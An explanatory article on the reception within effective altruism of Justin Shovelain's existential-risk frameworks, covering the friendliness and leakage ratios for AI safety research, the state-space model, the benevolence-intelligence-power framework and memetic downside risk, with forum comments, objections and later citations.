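# How Justin Shovelain's existential risk strategy ideas were received in effective altruism

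## Who is Justin Shovelain, and which of these ideas are his?

Justin Shovelain is a researcher on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. He co-founded the nonprofit Convergence Analysis. Since 2015 he has developed several frameworks for judging which actions reduce that risk and which might accidentally increase it. His readers come mostly from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it.

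Shovelain lists a master's degree in computer science and bachelor's degrees in computer science, mathematics and physics on his profile page. Over sixteen years he has worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, an early AI safety group), the Center for Applied Rationality (which teaches reasoning skills), the EA Global conferences and the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He calls Convergence a "quantitative long term strategy organization". "Quantitative" is a fair description because he often uses ratios, coordinate systems and vector fields in his work, though usually without measured numbers.

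Convergence Analysis says it began in 2017, when Shovelain and David Kristoffersson started to collaborate on existential risk strategy. Kristoffersson, who became Convergence's chief executive, mentioned in a forum comment that they were also both on the strategy team of the first AI Safety Camp. Until 2021 Convergence was a loose research collaboration with changing helpers. It published some of its findings and advised individuals and groups such as Lionheart Ventures, an investment firm. On its charity profile, it describes its core activity as interdisciplinary basic research on how to reduce existential risk, which it calls strategy research. The founders built a larger team between 2021 and 2023, and the organisation then moved towards AI governance. Most of the posts that made these ideas known are from the earlier period, and four of them appeared between February and July 2020.

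The ideas appeared on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's main place for written discussion. LessWrong is an older site about reasoning and AI, with many of the same readers. On both sites, people post essays without peer review, readers vote them up or down and argue in the comments, and authors sometimes revise the text in response.

### The basic concepts

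Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. In Bio(un)ethical's *#18 David Thorstad*, a podcast episode with a philosopher who thinks people often overestimate existential risks, the hosts define these risks as threats that could permanently destroy humanity's future or drastically curtail it. That would include a dystopia that never ends, but not a terrible war from which civilisation fully recovers. There is some dispute about how complete the loss must be. The philosopher Toby Ord refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Michael Aird, a Convergence researcher, wanted to change this to "the vast majority" of that potential. Kristoffersson thought Ord's shorter wording was good enough.

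Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists give existential risk special weight because an existential catastrophe would take away everything that later generations might have had. People who aren't longtermists can also worry about extinction, since it would kill everyone now alive. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson give minimising existential risk as an example of a high-level goal that follows from longtermist values. In its posts from this period, Convergence mostly starts from that goal and offers little argument for it.

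A downside risk is the risk that an action meant to do good will have an unintended bad effect. For example, someone who wants governments to take existential risk seriously might approach the wrong officials, or approach the right ones clumsily, and make them less willing to listen. Convergence Analysis points out that an action with a downside risk can still be worth taking if the likely benefits are large enough.

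The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. The usual example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Information hazards overlap with downside risks. A scientist who publishes the sequence to help vaccine makers creates both kinds of risk. If someone publishes it to cause harm, there is still an information hazard but no downside risk, because the harm is intended. Many downside risks also have nothing to do with true information.

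### Where differential progress came from

The most widely used idea in this family, "differential technological development", predates Convergence and came from Bostrom, not Shovelain. Bostrom introduced it in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He conceded that a ban probably cannot stop a feasible and lucrative technology in a world of many independent powers, but argued that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and, perhaps, in what order. They should therefore try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, this means working on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons.

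Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea in 2012, writing that a good outcome from advanced AI might depend on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, which are not technologies in the ordinary sense. They recommended "differential intellectual progress", in which work on making AI safe outpaces work on making it capable. In 2015, Brian Tomasik went further and suggested speeding up the social sciences and cosmopolitan attitudes relative to technology as a whole. The EA Forum's topic entry, *Differential progress*, cites both works alongside Bostrom's. Economists had meanwhile developed a related literature on "directed technical change", mostly to study how the direction of innovation affects wage inequality.

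Convergence's own post, from April 2020, mostly clarifies these terms. Aird wrote it and described nearly all of it as a summary of other people's usage. His one proposal was to nest the concepts, with differential technological development as part of differential intellectual progress, and that as part of differential progress. Differential progress means speeding up risk-reducing developments of any kind relative to risk-increasing ones. The spread of democracy might be a risk-reducing development, and the spread of nationalism a risk-increasing one. "Progress" here doesn't imply that a development is good, which confused readers, and Aird revised the post to explain it. Shovelain and Kristoffersson commented on a draft, which is too small a part to count the post among Shovelain's ideas.

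Bostrom's principle favors advancing safety over danger but doesn't specify amounts, and most real projects advance both. Shovelain and his co-authors added the question of how much danger is acceptable in a project for a given amount of safety.

### Who wrote what

Mckernon, in *Convergence Analysis (org)*, describes the organisation as a group focused on AI strategy research. Six of the posts on LessWrong's page for it carry Shovelain's name, and each has a second author. He seldom publishes alone, so the credits at the top or bottom of each post matter a good deal in working out which ideas are his.

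Ozzie Gooen and Shovelain wrote the earliest of the frameworks, a 2015 paper on ratios in AI safety research. Gooen presented it on the EA Forum as joint work and did not say who contributed what. Five years later, Aird linked to it as an older post "by Justin (and Ozzie Gooen)". The brackets may reflect how colleagues divided the credit, but they are weak evidence, so it is safer to treat the paper as joint work.

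The state-space model, which represents history as a path between good and bad outcomes, is the framework most clearly credited to Shovelain. *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (Kristoffersson and Shovelain, 2020) states in its first line that Shovelain developed the core ideas and assisted in the writing, while Kristoffersson was lead writer and editor.

Siebe Rozendal wrote the article on strategy research as a research assistant for Convergence, Shovelain "provided many of the ideas", and Kristoffersson did much of the editing. Rozendal and colleagues also present its main thesis as part of the motivation for founding Convergence, which suggests that the thesis came from the founders. Consistent with this, when a critic asked in the comments what research Convergence planned to do, Rozendal left the question to Kristoffersson and Shovelain, explaining that the collaboration had only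 been temporary.

Memetic downside risk, the risk of unintended harm from the way an idea changes as it spreads, is harder to attribute. Aird (2020) set out the concept under that name in *Memetic downside risks*. According to the credit line Convergence Analysis published with it, Aird based the post on an earlier one by Andrés Gómez Emilsson and Shovelain, with help and feedback from Shovelain and Kristoffersson. LessWrong lists the post on Shovelain's profile, but Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography gives Aird as the only author.

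In an earlier post, *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*, Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson listed eight ways in which ideas tend to mutate: towards noise, simplicity, ease of memorisation, arms races, salience, social signalling, overselling and usefulness. Aird reduced these to four main directions and treated random noise separately. Overselling became "perceived usefulness", signalling became a kind of usefulness, and only the arms races were dropped. The advice to worry most about ideas that are both new and potentially powerful also comes from the earlier post. Aird named the concept, carefully worked out how it fits with downside risks and information hazards, and supplied most of the examples. Most of the substance was already in the earlier post, which does not show which ideas were Shovelain's and which were Gómez Emilsson's.

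The remaining idea is the BIP framework, which is used to judge actions by their effect on actors' benevolence, intelligence and power. MichaelA and Shovelain (2020) present it in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*; MichaelA is Aird's forum name. The post builds on earlier work by Shovelain and an earlier draft by Sara Haxhia. Aird evidently did the writing, since the acknowledgements are in the first person and include thanks to "Justin" for comments. The credits don't describe what the earlier work contained, so Shovelain's part in BIP is harder to weigh than his part in the state-space model, even though his name is on both.

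Shovelain contributed to three texts that share a line of reasoning, which is another clue that it is distinctively his. The post on meme hazards argues briefly that if aligned AI is 100 times harder to build than unaligned AI, alignment research does net harm when it advances unaligned AI by more than a hundredth as much as it advances aligned AI. The 2015 paper uses the same reasoning at greater length, and the state-space model is based on the same comparison of distances. Gooen, Gómez Emilsson and Kristoffersson each co-wrote only one of the three texts.

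### What karma, comments and links can show

The most visible public sign of how readers received posts on the two forums is karma, the vote score of a post or comment. Votes from established users count for more, so karma doesn't show how many people voted. It also doesn't show whether anyone used the ideas. The BIP post has 82 points on the EA Forum and the state-space post has 24, so the first pleased more readers, or readers whose votes count for more. The twenty posts on Shovelain's LessWrong profile from January 2020 to May 2025 have scores between 6 and 43. The top score on the site's page for Convergence is 91, for a post on the race to superintelligence by Corin Katzke and a co-author.

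Comments are better evidence than scores, since a commenter has to have read the post and thought about it, but they don't measure approval. A post by Aird and Shovelain on using vector fields to visualise preferences drew 33 comments with a score of 43, while Hamish Hobbs's 2022 post announcing a preprint on differential technology development has 65 points and no comments. The number of comments can also mislead, depending on who wrote them. Of the seven under the state-space post, Kristoffersson wrote two, Aird one and Rozendal one, and the authors had already thanked both Aird and Rozendal for help with the draft. The other three came from two people outside that group.

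Links to a post from later posts or comments are the closest equivalent to journal citations, and some versions of the forums list them automatically. But Convergence's writers often linked to one another. The BIP post links to the article on strategy research and the post on vector fields, and in the comments Aird recommends the post on memetic downside risk. Including these links would overstate outside interest, so anyone counting links has to check who wrote each one.

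All three measures miss influence that leaves no public record. Convergence advised Lionheart Ventures and others privately, and if an investor turned down a company because of something Shovelain said about ratios, it would not appear on any forum. Uncredited use is nearly as hard to detect. In a comment under a later LessWrong article, Shovelain linked to the 2015 paper as the origin of a "fuel tank metaphor" that the user Raemon had brought up in the discussion. If he is right, the paper's imagery was still in use years later. But Shovelain posted the link himself, so a strict count of outside links would exclude it.

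MichaelA and Shovelain list several earlier ideas that resemble BIP, including a talk by Stefan Schubert on three obstacles to doing the most good and another by Jade Leung. They add that they had not yet watched either talk when they developed the framework. People who work on the same problems and read the same material often arrive at similar frameworks, so a later one that sorts actors by motive and competence may owe nothing to BIP.

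## How were his models of differential progress used and disputed?

In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), Gooen and Shovelain proposed a numerical test for projects that advance both safety and danger. In 2020, Kristoffersson and Shovelain drew much the same comparison as a diagram. Several readers found the intuition useful, but others doubted that anyone could ever measure the quantities involved.

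### The friendliness ratio and the leakage ratio

The 2015 paper is about general AI, which could do any intellectual task a human can. Gooen and Shovelain call a general AI "friendly" if it has values that humans would favour. They think people who build one without understanding how to make it friendly will probably end up with an unfriendly one.

The friendliness ratio is F/G, where F is the amount of research still needed to build a friendly general AI and G is the amount still needed to build any general AI. Gooen and Shovelain expect the ratio to be well above 1 because, on their reading of the existing literature, safety is the harder problem.

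If a project yields p units of safety research and q units of general AI research, F − p and G − q remain. The new ratio, (F − p)/(G − q), is lower than the old one only if p/q is greater than F/G. So a project helps only if its ratio of safety to general research exceeds the world's friendliness ratio. The leakage ratio, q/p, is the amount of general AI research that a project produces per unit of safety research. It must be below G/F for the project to help.

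In the paper's main example, F is 2000 and G is 200, which gives a friendliness ratio of 10 and a leakage limit of 0.1. Gooen and Shovelain compare three imaginary projects. To show what happens to F/G, the table assumes that each project produces 10 units of general AI research, an assumption that isn't in the paper.

| Project | Leakage ratio | Safety research produced | F/G afterwards (10 before) |
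|---|---|---|---|
| Rat simulation | 0.17 | about 60 | 10.2 |
| Math paper | 0.09 | about 110 | 9.9 |
| Technical advocacy for friendly AI | 0.07 | about 140 | 9.8 |

The rat simulation produces six times as much safety research as general AI research, but it still does harm because it covers a smaller share of the distance to friendly AI than to general AI. Its 60 units of safety research cover 3% of the distance to friendly AI, while its 10 units of general AI research cover 5% of the distance to general AI. The math paper narrowly passes this test because it covers 5.5% of the distance to friendly AI and 5% of the distance to general AI.

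Under this model, a project has to do much more for safety than for danger to count as good, and the standard gets stricter as G shrinks. Most people would call a project good if it simply did more for safety than for danger.

### How fast a safety venture must work

The test for single projects ignores time. Gooen and Shovelain therefore add a model of a "venture", a group or set of groups that takes responsibility for making sure friendly AI comes first. Say the venture produces a units of safety research and b units of general AI research a year, and the rest of the world produces A and B. If these rates stay constant, the world reaches friendly AI after F/(a + A) years and general AI after G/(b + B) years. The venture needs the first time to be shorter, which works out as:

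a > (F/G) × (b + B) − A

For each unit that the venture leaks, it has to do F/G extra units of safety research. Even a venture that leaks nothing has to make up for everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. If F/G is still 10 and the rest of the world produces 20 units of general research and 10 of safety research a year, a venture with no leakage needs to produce more than 190 units of safety research a year, nineteen times everyone else's output. If it doubles that to 380, it can leak just under 19 units, a leakage ratio of 0.05. This is lower than the limit of 0.1 for a single project because the venture must also offset other people's leakage.

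Waiting lowers the acceptable leakage. After five years at the outside world's rates, F would be 1950 and G would be 100, so the friendliness ratio would nearly double to 19.5. Gooen and Shovelain warn that the acceptable leakage for a slow venture may be so low that it can hardly publish anything.

They called the numbers in their own example "a bit depressing" but saw some reasons for optimism. Only research that reaches whoever eventually builds general AI counts as leakage, so safety groups could share risky results among themselves. Companies keep much of their hard AI work private, which slows its spread. F might also be surprisingly small.

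### The state-space model

Kristoffersson and Shovelain turned the two remaining amounts into coordinates. In their simplest diagram, the horizontal axis is the world's distance from unfriendly AI and the vertical axis is its distance from friendly AI. The world is a point in the upper right quadrant, and history is the path it traces until either coordinate falls below zero. The path ends in either existential catastrophe or a society with enough wisdom and coordination to protect itself from existential risk for good. Both end states are "absorbing", meaning that the world can't leave them.

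The 2015 example fits this picture. The world starts at 200 across and 2000 up, and a straight line from there to the corner has a slope of 10, which is the friendliness ratio. A steeper path reaches friendly AI first, and a shallower one reaches unfriendly AI first.

The diagram can also show bends in the path and uncertainty about where the world is now, which a single ratio can't. Kristoffersson and Shovelain suggest representing this uncertainty as a probability distribution that moves over time like a random walk with drift. They also expect the diagram to help people identify where they disagree. Two researchers might agree on how far a safety programme would bend the path but disagree on whether to fund it, because one thinks unfriendly AI is already too close for the bend to matter.

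The model has no agreed measure of distance. Kristoffersson and Shovelain list work hours, bits of information, computing time, calendar time and probability as candidates, but don't choose one. Changing hours to days doesn't affect the result, because the test compares the share of each distance that a project covers. But a single insight might take few work hours and greatly raise the probability of general AI, in which case a project could pass the test on one measure and fail it on the other. Until someone picks a measure, people can use the diagram to see what they disagree about, but not to work out who is right.

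Rozendal, who had helped with the draft, commented that the model undercuts the common view that research is good if it moves a field more towards a good outcome than towards a bad one. He proposed replacing that view with what is in effect the 2015 rule. If friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is 10 units away, a funder should refuse any project that produces less than ten units of progress towards friendly AI for each unit towards unfriendly AI. Rozendal would also refuse any project with a 1% or higher chance of covering all 10 units to unfriendly AI. He thought the main difficulty would be enforcement, given competition between China, the United States and the European Union, but that researchers could still apply the rule to themselves, with a discount for their optimism about their own work. Aird replied that the 2015 paper contained similar arguments.

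Adam Shimi, who was working on distributed computing, was explaining to a friend why he wanted to move to AI safety, and the diagram gave him a better way to put it. He wrote that computing research lengthens the arrow that shows where the world is heading, while safety research turns it. He wasn't sure the world was heading in the right direction, so he preferred to work on turning the arrow. Kristoffersson replied that this was exactly the intuition they had in mind.

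The comparison is good, but it needs an extra step. Moving faster along a fixed path doesn't change where the path ends, and does harm only because it leaves less time to turn. Shimi also asked about adding speed and uncertainty to the picture, and Kristoffersson said that this would be part of further work.

### Objections and replies

The most substantial exchange was with a LessWrong user called jessicat, who rejected the division of research into two separate bodies of work. jessicat thought safety research is mostly about finding a way to reduce the problem of friendly AI to the problem of general AI, for example by finding a design that is safe as long as its reinforcement learning component works well enough. Finding the reduction could take less work than building general AI, and after that any progress in general AI would also help with friendly AI.

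The authors replied that the research needed for the reduction is F. If it is small, the friendliness ratio is low and leakage matters little. jessicat accepted that the framework could handle this, but only in two stages. While researchers look for the reduction, F is small and leakage is low. Once they have it, the remaining work is general AI research, which would almost certainly make unfriendly AI possible before friendly AI was ready. jessicat concluded that a careful group would have to develop those capabilities in secret. The authors' side doubted that anyone could keep such a secret for more than about twenty years.

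This exposes a limit of the ratio test. If some insights are necessary for both kinds of AI, each counts equally towards F and G and so fails the test badly, even though nobody can build friendly AI without them. In that case, the test works better as advice about the order in which to do the work than as advice about what to avoid. The authors' side ended up close to this view, suggesting that a group should start with the work that needs no secrecy.

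In the same thread, they said they thought their most controversial assumption was that whichever threshold the world reaches first settles the outcome, and they hoped it was false. They conceded that "this model isn't very useful" if people have a long time to work on a general AI and make it safe as it develops. Another commenter thought this conceded too much, because the model could still be useful if an AI became dangerous within the months or years its operators needed to check its motives, rather than within moments. That seems right, but it makes the threshold a matter of degree, which the equations don't allow for.

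Other readers objected to the mathematics. One said it only decorated an idea that would fit in a sentence. Another compared the model to a video game in which players collect research points, and asked how anyone would quantify F and G. A defender answered that people had said the same about the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but that it had at least led people to ask about its factors. He or she also suggested looking at how the Manhattan Project judged its progress against rival programmes. The authors agreed that the theory would be much more useful once somebody had estimated real leakage ratios, and said the paper was meant to supply the equations.

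The critics have the stronger argument about measurement. The test requires less than they supposed, since a researcher only has to judge whether a project covers a larger share of one distance than of the other, but nobody knows how to estimate those shares either.

One commenter suggested that somebody who doesn't know F/G can still ask whether a project's ratio of safety research to general research is higher than the world's average. If the world produces 2 units of safety research for every 3 of general research, a project that produces 3 units of safety research and 4 of general research raises the average. This test and the one that uses F/G can give opposite answers.

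The rat simulation would produce 60 units of safety research and 10 of general research. If the rest of the world produces one unit of safety research for every two of general research, the simulation would raise the total safety research done by the time general AI arrives from 100 units to 155. Its ratio of safety to general research is far higher than the average, and it would save the world if F were 150, but it would make no difference if F were 2000.

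Now suppose the rest of the world averages ten to one and is just on course to reach 2000 in time. With the simulation, it reaches only 1960 and fails. The strict test is therefore right for a world on the edge of success, and comparison with the average is better for a world that is far behind and unsure how much safety research it needs. Gooen favored the strict test in 2022, when another EA Forum user proposed comparison with the average. He argued that doing a bit of harm is still not good, even if the average participant does a lot.

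All of this assumes that a project's general AI research wouldn't have happened otherwise. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a 2019 LessWrong post, describes a rough consensus that safety researchers needn't worry much about advancing capabilities, because someone else would probably do the same work within six months. If so, the leakage is only that the research arrives up to six months sooner. The post mostly agrees but raises the possibility of motivated reasoning, since researchers have an interest in believing this, and calls for one to four people to study the question carefully.

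In August 2023 nathanhb raised a broader objection in a comment under the state-space post. nathanhb pictured the path to safe AI as a narrow ridge with deadly falls on both sides. The danger would begin once a greedy person could tell a model to go online and make money, and the model could do it. nathanhb thought this was only a few years away and that nothing safety researchers did in the meantime would change it. Carefully choosing research that speeds up safety more than capabilities might then be a distraction from governance and from safety work in general. In the venture model's terms, the objection is that B, the general AI research done by everyone else, is so large that no one project's leakage matters. That could well be true of most projects, but it is less convincing for the rare technique that the whole industry adopts.

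### Who linked to the models

The 2015 paper's page on LessWrong lists twelve incoming links, the latest from July 2023. At least ten come from the authors or from Convergence:

- Gooen's announcement on the EA Forum, and his 2022 comment about the world average
- both copies of a 2020 post on safety regulators, a Convergence post on mapping downside risks, and Aird's reply to Rozendal
- three comments that Shovelain left under other people's posts in 2023
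- a Convergence post on interpretability, also from 2023

The other two may come from outsiders. They are a comment under the 2019 post on trading off capabilities and safety, and a 2020 EA Forum post about criteria for choosing causes.

The 2023 links may seem to show a revival of interest. That April, *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argued on LessWrong that people shouldn't sort techniques into "alignment" and "capabilities", because most contribute to both. Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF made models more useful commercially, but the post complained that it brought too little of the kind of alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

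This is very close to the leakage ratio, but the post doesn't mention the 2015 paper. Shovelain's comment history, *All of JustinShovelain's Comments + Replies*, shows that he added the links to both models himself. He correctly pointed out that his version goes further, because it compares a project with the remaining research.

Charlie Steiner, however, who was writing about dual use at the time, replied that those links were welcome and soon published *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023). Steiner compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery unlocks others. In this comparison, some branches lead to beneficial superintelligence and others to dangerous superintelligence, and a discovery's value depends on what it unlocks and what the other players are likely to do next.

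When Shovelain linked his models again under this post, Steiner explained that the technology tree was largely a reaction to pictures like these. Steiner had found that ratios and two-axis diagrams summarised the results of decisions about research priorities but didn't help to lay out the reasoning. Shovelain answered that some underlying causal structure determines the ratios and that a technology tree captures part of it.

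This disagreement is the clearest case of outside influence from either model. Steiner's post later received twenty incoming links, some as late as June 2025.

The discussion under Steiner's post also bears on Shovelain's claim that the "fuel tank metaphor" began with the 2015 paper. Raemon had heard it from Andrew Critch in conversation. Critch may have got it from the paper or thought of it independently.

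Convergence's interpretability post, *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), reached more people. In it, Mckernon wrote up Shovelain's argument that interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, can also make AI more powerful, since people can more easily improve a model they understand. Mckernon's evidence includes two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that earlier interpretability research by Anthropic had motivated the work. He advises researchers to favor work on a model's values over work on its plans, and explanations meant for humans over ones an AI could use to improve itself.

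Two widely read reviews of AI safety research, from November 2023 and December 2024, linked to this post. The post keeps the idea of leakage but calculates no ratios, so the non-mathematical part of the theory spread most widely.

### Similar arguments in later work

The list of links covers only the forums, so it can't show whether these models were cited by academics who write about differential technology development or by advocates of defensive acceleration, who want to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. Nothing on the list suggests that either group cited them. Both groups can base their arguments on Bostrom's principle alone, which is much better known.

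Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, for example, proposes that an international project should have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a certain amount of computing power and aim at automating AI research or chip design, or at potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. This sorts AI systems by their purpose. Applying it doesn't require estimating F or G, and Bostrom's principle is enough to motivate it.

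In the LessWrong discussion of *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026), one contributor argues that ordinary capabilities work now helps safety, because current models are aligned enough to assist with alignment research and better models assist more. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, is much more useful for empirical alignment work than Opus 4.1. The argument conflicts with Gooen and Shovelain's 2015 assumption that research inside the venture and research outside it don't affect each other's pace. If outside progress speeds up the venture's safety work, a rise in B also raises a, and the venture can tolerate more general AI research than their formula allows. The contributor acknowledges that the argument depends on models staying about as aligned as they are now.

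*When capabilities work is the safe bet* questions the idea of a single F. If large language models are easier to align than other routes to superintelligence, a safety-minded researcher could reasonably work on making them more capable so that they reach superintelligence first. This work would fail the leakage test but might still reduce the risk by moving the world onto a route where F is smaller. The post gives some figures for how much difference this would make but warns readers not to take them seriously.

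## How were the BIP framework and memetic downside risk received?

The ratio and state-space models are ways to judge a project by the research it produces. BIP and memetic downside risk are instead about people, specifically who gains from an action and what happens to an idea once others start repeating it.

### Benevolence, intelligence and power

In BIP, an actor can be a person, a group, an institution or humanity as a whole. MichaelA and Shovelain define benevolence as how well an actor's moral beliefs or values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. Their illustrative scale has a completely impartial altruist at the top, a typical person in the middle, and terrorists, dictators and sadists at the bottom. Intelligence is any intellectual ability or factual belief that helps an actor make and carry out plans in line with its values, such as forecasting skill or knowledge. Power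 is any other means of carrying out plans, such as wealth, political influence, persuasiveness or physical force.

Benevolence and intelligence are harder to tell apart than they seem. Two people who sincerely want to help future generations can be equally benevolent even if one supports work on existential risk and the other campaigns against nuclear power. In the paper's example, the campaigner has the worse plan, which counts as a lack of intelligence.

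This distinction explains their ranking of the three factors. They think more benevolence will very rarely make the future worse. More intelligence can help a well-meaning person notice a mistaken plan, but it can also help a malicious person carry out a bad one. More power doesn't help anyone notice a mistake, and a well-meaning but misguided person who gains power may do harm faster. So more intelligence is good only above some threshold of benevolence, and more power only above some threshold combination of benevolence and intelligence. They allow an exception for actors who can use power to buy intelligence, as a foundation does when it hires research analysts.

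Suppose a foundation is considering whether to train officials from an authoritarian state's military. If the military is self-interested but not sadistic, a course on global priorities research may be safe, while a course on biotechnology could help it develop weapons. The biotechnology course would do more harm if the military were already rich and well equipped, because the military could act on what it learned. Giving it money or political influence would also be harmful. The foundation would do better to offer the training to applicants whose past work shows concern for everyone's welfare.

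The post illustrates these relationships with a graph of arrows. A simple formula that isn't in the post behaves the same way: V = (B − t) × I, where V is the actor's effect on the future, B is benevolence, I is intelligence and t is the threshold. If t is 5, an actor with a benevolence of 3 and an intelligence of 4 has an effect of −8. Raising its intelligence to 6 changes the effect to −12, while raising its benevolence to 5 brings it to zero. For an actor with a benevolence of 8, raising intelligence from 4 to 6 increases the effect from 12 to 18. The post treats power the same way in a second graph, with a combination of benevolence and intelligence in place of benevolence alone.

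As with F and G, nobody has measured the threshold. MichaelA and Shovelain say that finding it is "not a trivial matter" and that it varies with the kind of knowledge or power on offer, but they think it helps to know that one probably exists. That is reasonable for extreme cases like terrorists, but knowing a threshold exists helps much less with a somewhat nationalistic civil servant, who is closer to the people a longtermist adviser would meet.

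### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a longtermist researcher, raised the main objection the day after the post appeared. His comment has 33 points, more than three times as many as any other in the thread.

Shulman worried that people tend to use "power" to mean a flexible ability to pursue any goal, good or bad, when many resources help with some goals much more than others. Rigorous, reproducible science gives prestige to scientists who get real results, but its norms make it hard for them to use that prestige to promote pseudoscience. Democracy gives power to people who can win elections and ties them to popular approval. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, may gain a lot of influence over donors, but it couldn't send most of them to a charity that had failed in well-designed trials. Shulman thought altruists should be especially interested in tools like these, which favour correct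 views. Flexible power is more useful to selfish people and people whose aims hold up badly under scrutiny.

Stefan Schubert made the point more generally, suggesting that people could create structures, norms and practices that enable anyone to do good effectively, instead of, or perhaps as well as, giving flexible power to supposedly benevolent and intelligent actors.

Kristoffersson called these excellent points and added them to Convergence's list of topics to develop. Aird also agreed and said much the same was true of intelligence, since knowledge about effective altruism is more useful to someone who wants to benefit the world than to someone who wants to get rich. But he argued that BIP "technically" already covered Shulman's point. It defines power as whatever helps an actor carry out its plans, so a tool that is more useful for good plans gives more power to good actors.

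He accepted that the post hadn't made this clear and edited it. He added a footnote on intelligence and one on power that credits Shulman, and moved a remark about how thresholds vary from a footnote into the main text. He also wrote that it may often be better to use a framework for assessing the tool directly instead of the people who will receive it.

Aird's reply shows that BIP can describe Shulman's cases, but Shulman's main point was about where altruists should look for good actions, and the definitions don't help with that. Suppose a funder can either give a laboratory a large unrestricted grant or pay for independent replications of studies across the whole field. To assess the grant with BIP, the funder has to judge the laboratory's values and competence. Replication helps the laboratories with real results and exposes the others, so the funder doesn't need to know in advance which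 are which. BIP can describe the outcome as more power for honest scientists, but none of its nine implications would have led the funder to think of replication.

The edits also leave the post with two descriptions of the same fact. If an authoritarian government can't do much harm with a course on global priorities, the main text says that the threshold for this kind of knowledge is lower, while the new footnote implies that the government has gained less intelligence. Either description works, but defining power and intelligence by an actor's aims makes the warning against giving power to bad actors close to a tautology, because "power" already means whatever helps them do what they want.

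Shulman's approach still requires judging actors, though. Somebody has to pay for institutions like these and defend them, which takes flexible power. The institutions can also reward the wrong thing from a longtermist's point of view, because democracy rewards popular approval and future generations can't vote. Schubert's "in addition to" is therefore easier to defend than his "instead of".

### Incentives and tractability

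Edo Arad suggested that an actor's incentives should count as part of its benevolence. Academic scientists, for example, have incentives to produce knowledge useful to society, whatever their private morals. Arad thought outside incentives might be stronger than morality, especially in large organisations.

Aird agreed that incentives fit best under benevolence. He reasoned that someone who follows incentives in effect holds the "moral" belief that they should, which is a bit like putting self-interest first. He admitted this was "not a super clean fit" and said an earlier draft, which defined benevolence as the quality of an actor's high-level values or goals, might have made it clearer. The published definition still mentions only moral beliefs and values. He was also unsure where willpower fit, since it helps people carry out their plans but affects which values they act on.

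Arad's point matters more for institutions than for individuals. MichaelA and Shovelain note that a company's main goals may not be the main goals of any director or employee. Changing the company's incentives could then make it more "benevolent" without changing anyone's moral beliefs, which brings the framework closer to Schubert's structures and norms. Arad added that the factors affect one another, and gave the example of economic growth making people less violent.

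Another reader, Marisa Jurczyk, asked how easy it is to increase each factor, and suspected that benevolence might be the hardest. This is a serious problem for anyone using the ranking to choose projects, because it treats all three as equally easy to improve. Aird replied that the comparison should include only increases that do good. It may be easy to make people more powerful in general but hard to do so only for people above the threshold. He also expected the difficulty to vary widely within each factor. For instance, it is probably easier to teach someone facts about existential risk than to improve their critical thinking. He acknowledged that answering the question properly would take empirical work.

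### Later uses and a parallel framework

The clearest later use of BIP is in an EA Forum post from about 2021 on how longtermists should assess a possible world government or other strong global institution. An intern at the research organisation Rethink Priorities wrote it. The post quotes BIP's definitions, copies its main implications and cites Aird and Shovelain, so BIP clearly influenced it. But the post isn't entirely independent, because Aird gave feedback on it.

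The intern renamed intelligence "competence", which more naturally covers an institution's ability to coordinate its own parts, and added two factors, stability and scope. Stability is how likely an institution is to keep its values and capabilities. A benevolent government is worth less if its values might change with its next leader, but instability in a malevolent government can be good. Some twentieth-century totalitarian regimes collapsed partly because a new leader had different values. Scope is how much of civilisation the institution controls, and how completely. In the intern's example, a future in which a well-meaning institution controls 5% and the rest is worthless seems far better than one controlled entirely by a single ruler with worthless values. This is a reason to limit the scope of any institution that isn't benevolent enough.

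These additions improve BIP for this purpose because they cover change over time and total control, which the original three factors leave out. But the adaptation also shows how loosely BIP's terms can be used. In the adaptation, the incentives of an institution's internal parts fall under competence, although Aird had put incentives under benevolence. A world government that treated people poorly for some time might also still count as somewhat "benevolent" under it, if the government's existence reduced extinction risk by ending competition between states. This use of the term is based on the government's effects, whereas BIP defines benevolence by an actor's values.

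Owen Cotton-Barratt, another longtermist researcher, had been developing what Aird called a "somewhat similar" set of ideas, though Aird didn't claim any influence. Cotton-Barratt discussed them for about an hour in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, recorded in February 2020 and released that December. The BIP post appeared in July, between the recording and the release, so neither the interview nor the post could have drawn on the other's published version.

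Cotton-Barratt observed in his own posts that people who become more strategic without becoming more virtuous could do much more harm, because they might move into work where more is at stake. This is close to BIP's warning about intelligence. A commenter suggested that the same could happen to people who become more altruistic without becoming better at finding the truth. They might have blundered anyway, but now they would do it in more important work or in the name of a movement. Cotton-Barratt said this was the kind of thing he had in mind. The commenter's point is a good argument against BIP's most confident claim, that more benevolence is very rarely harmful even in an actor with little intelligence.

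There is no known use of BIP from 2025 or 2026, though private or uncredited use would leave no trace.

### How ideas change as they spread

Memetic downside risk is based on memetics, which treats the spread of ideas as analogous to the spread of genes. People copy ideas imperfectly, and some versions spread better than others. Convergence Analysis gives the example of "earning to give", or earning more money in order to donate more. 80,000 Hours popularised the idea and became known mainly for it, although it thought only a minority of people should earn to give. The organisation says this reputation put off people who would otherwise have been interested in its work.

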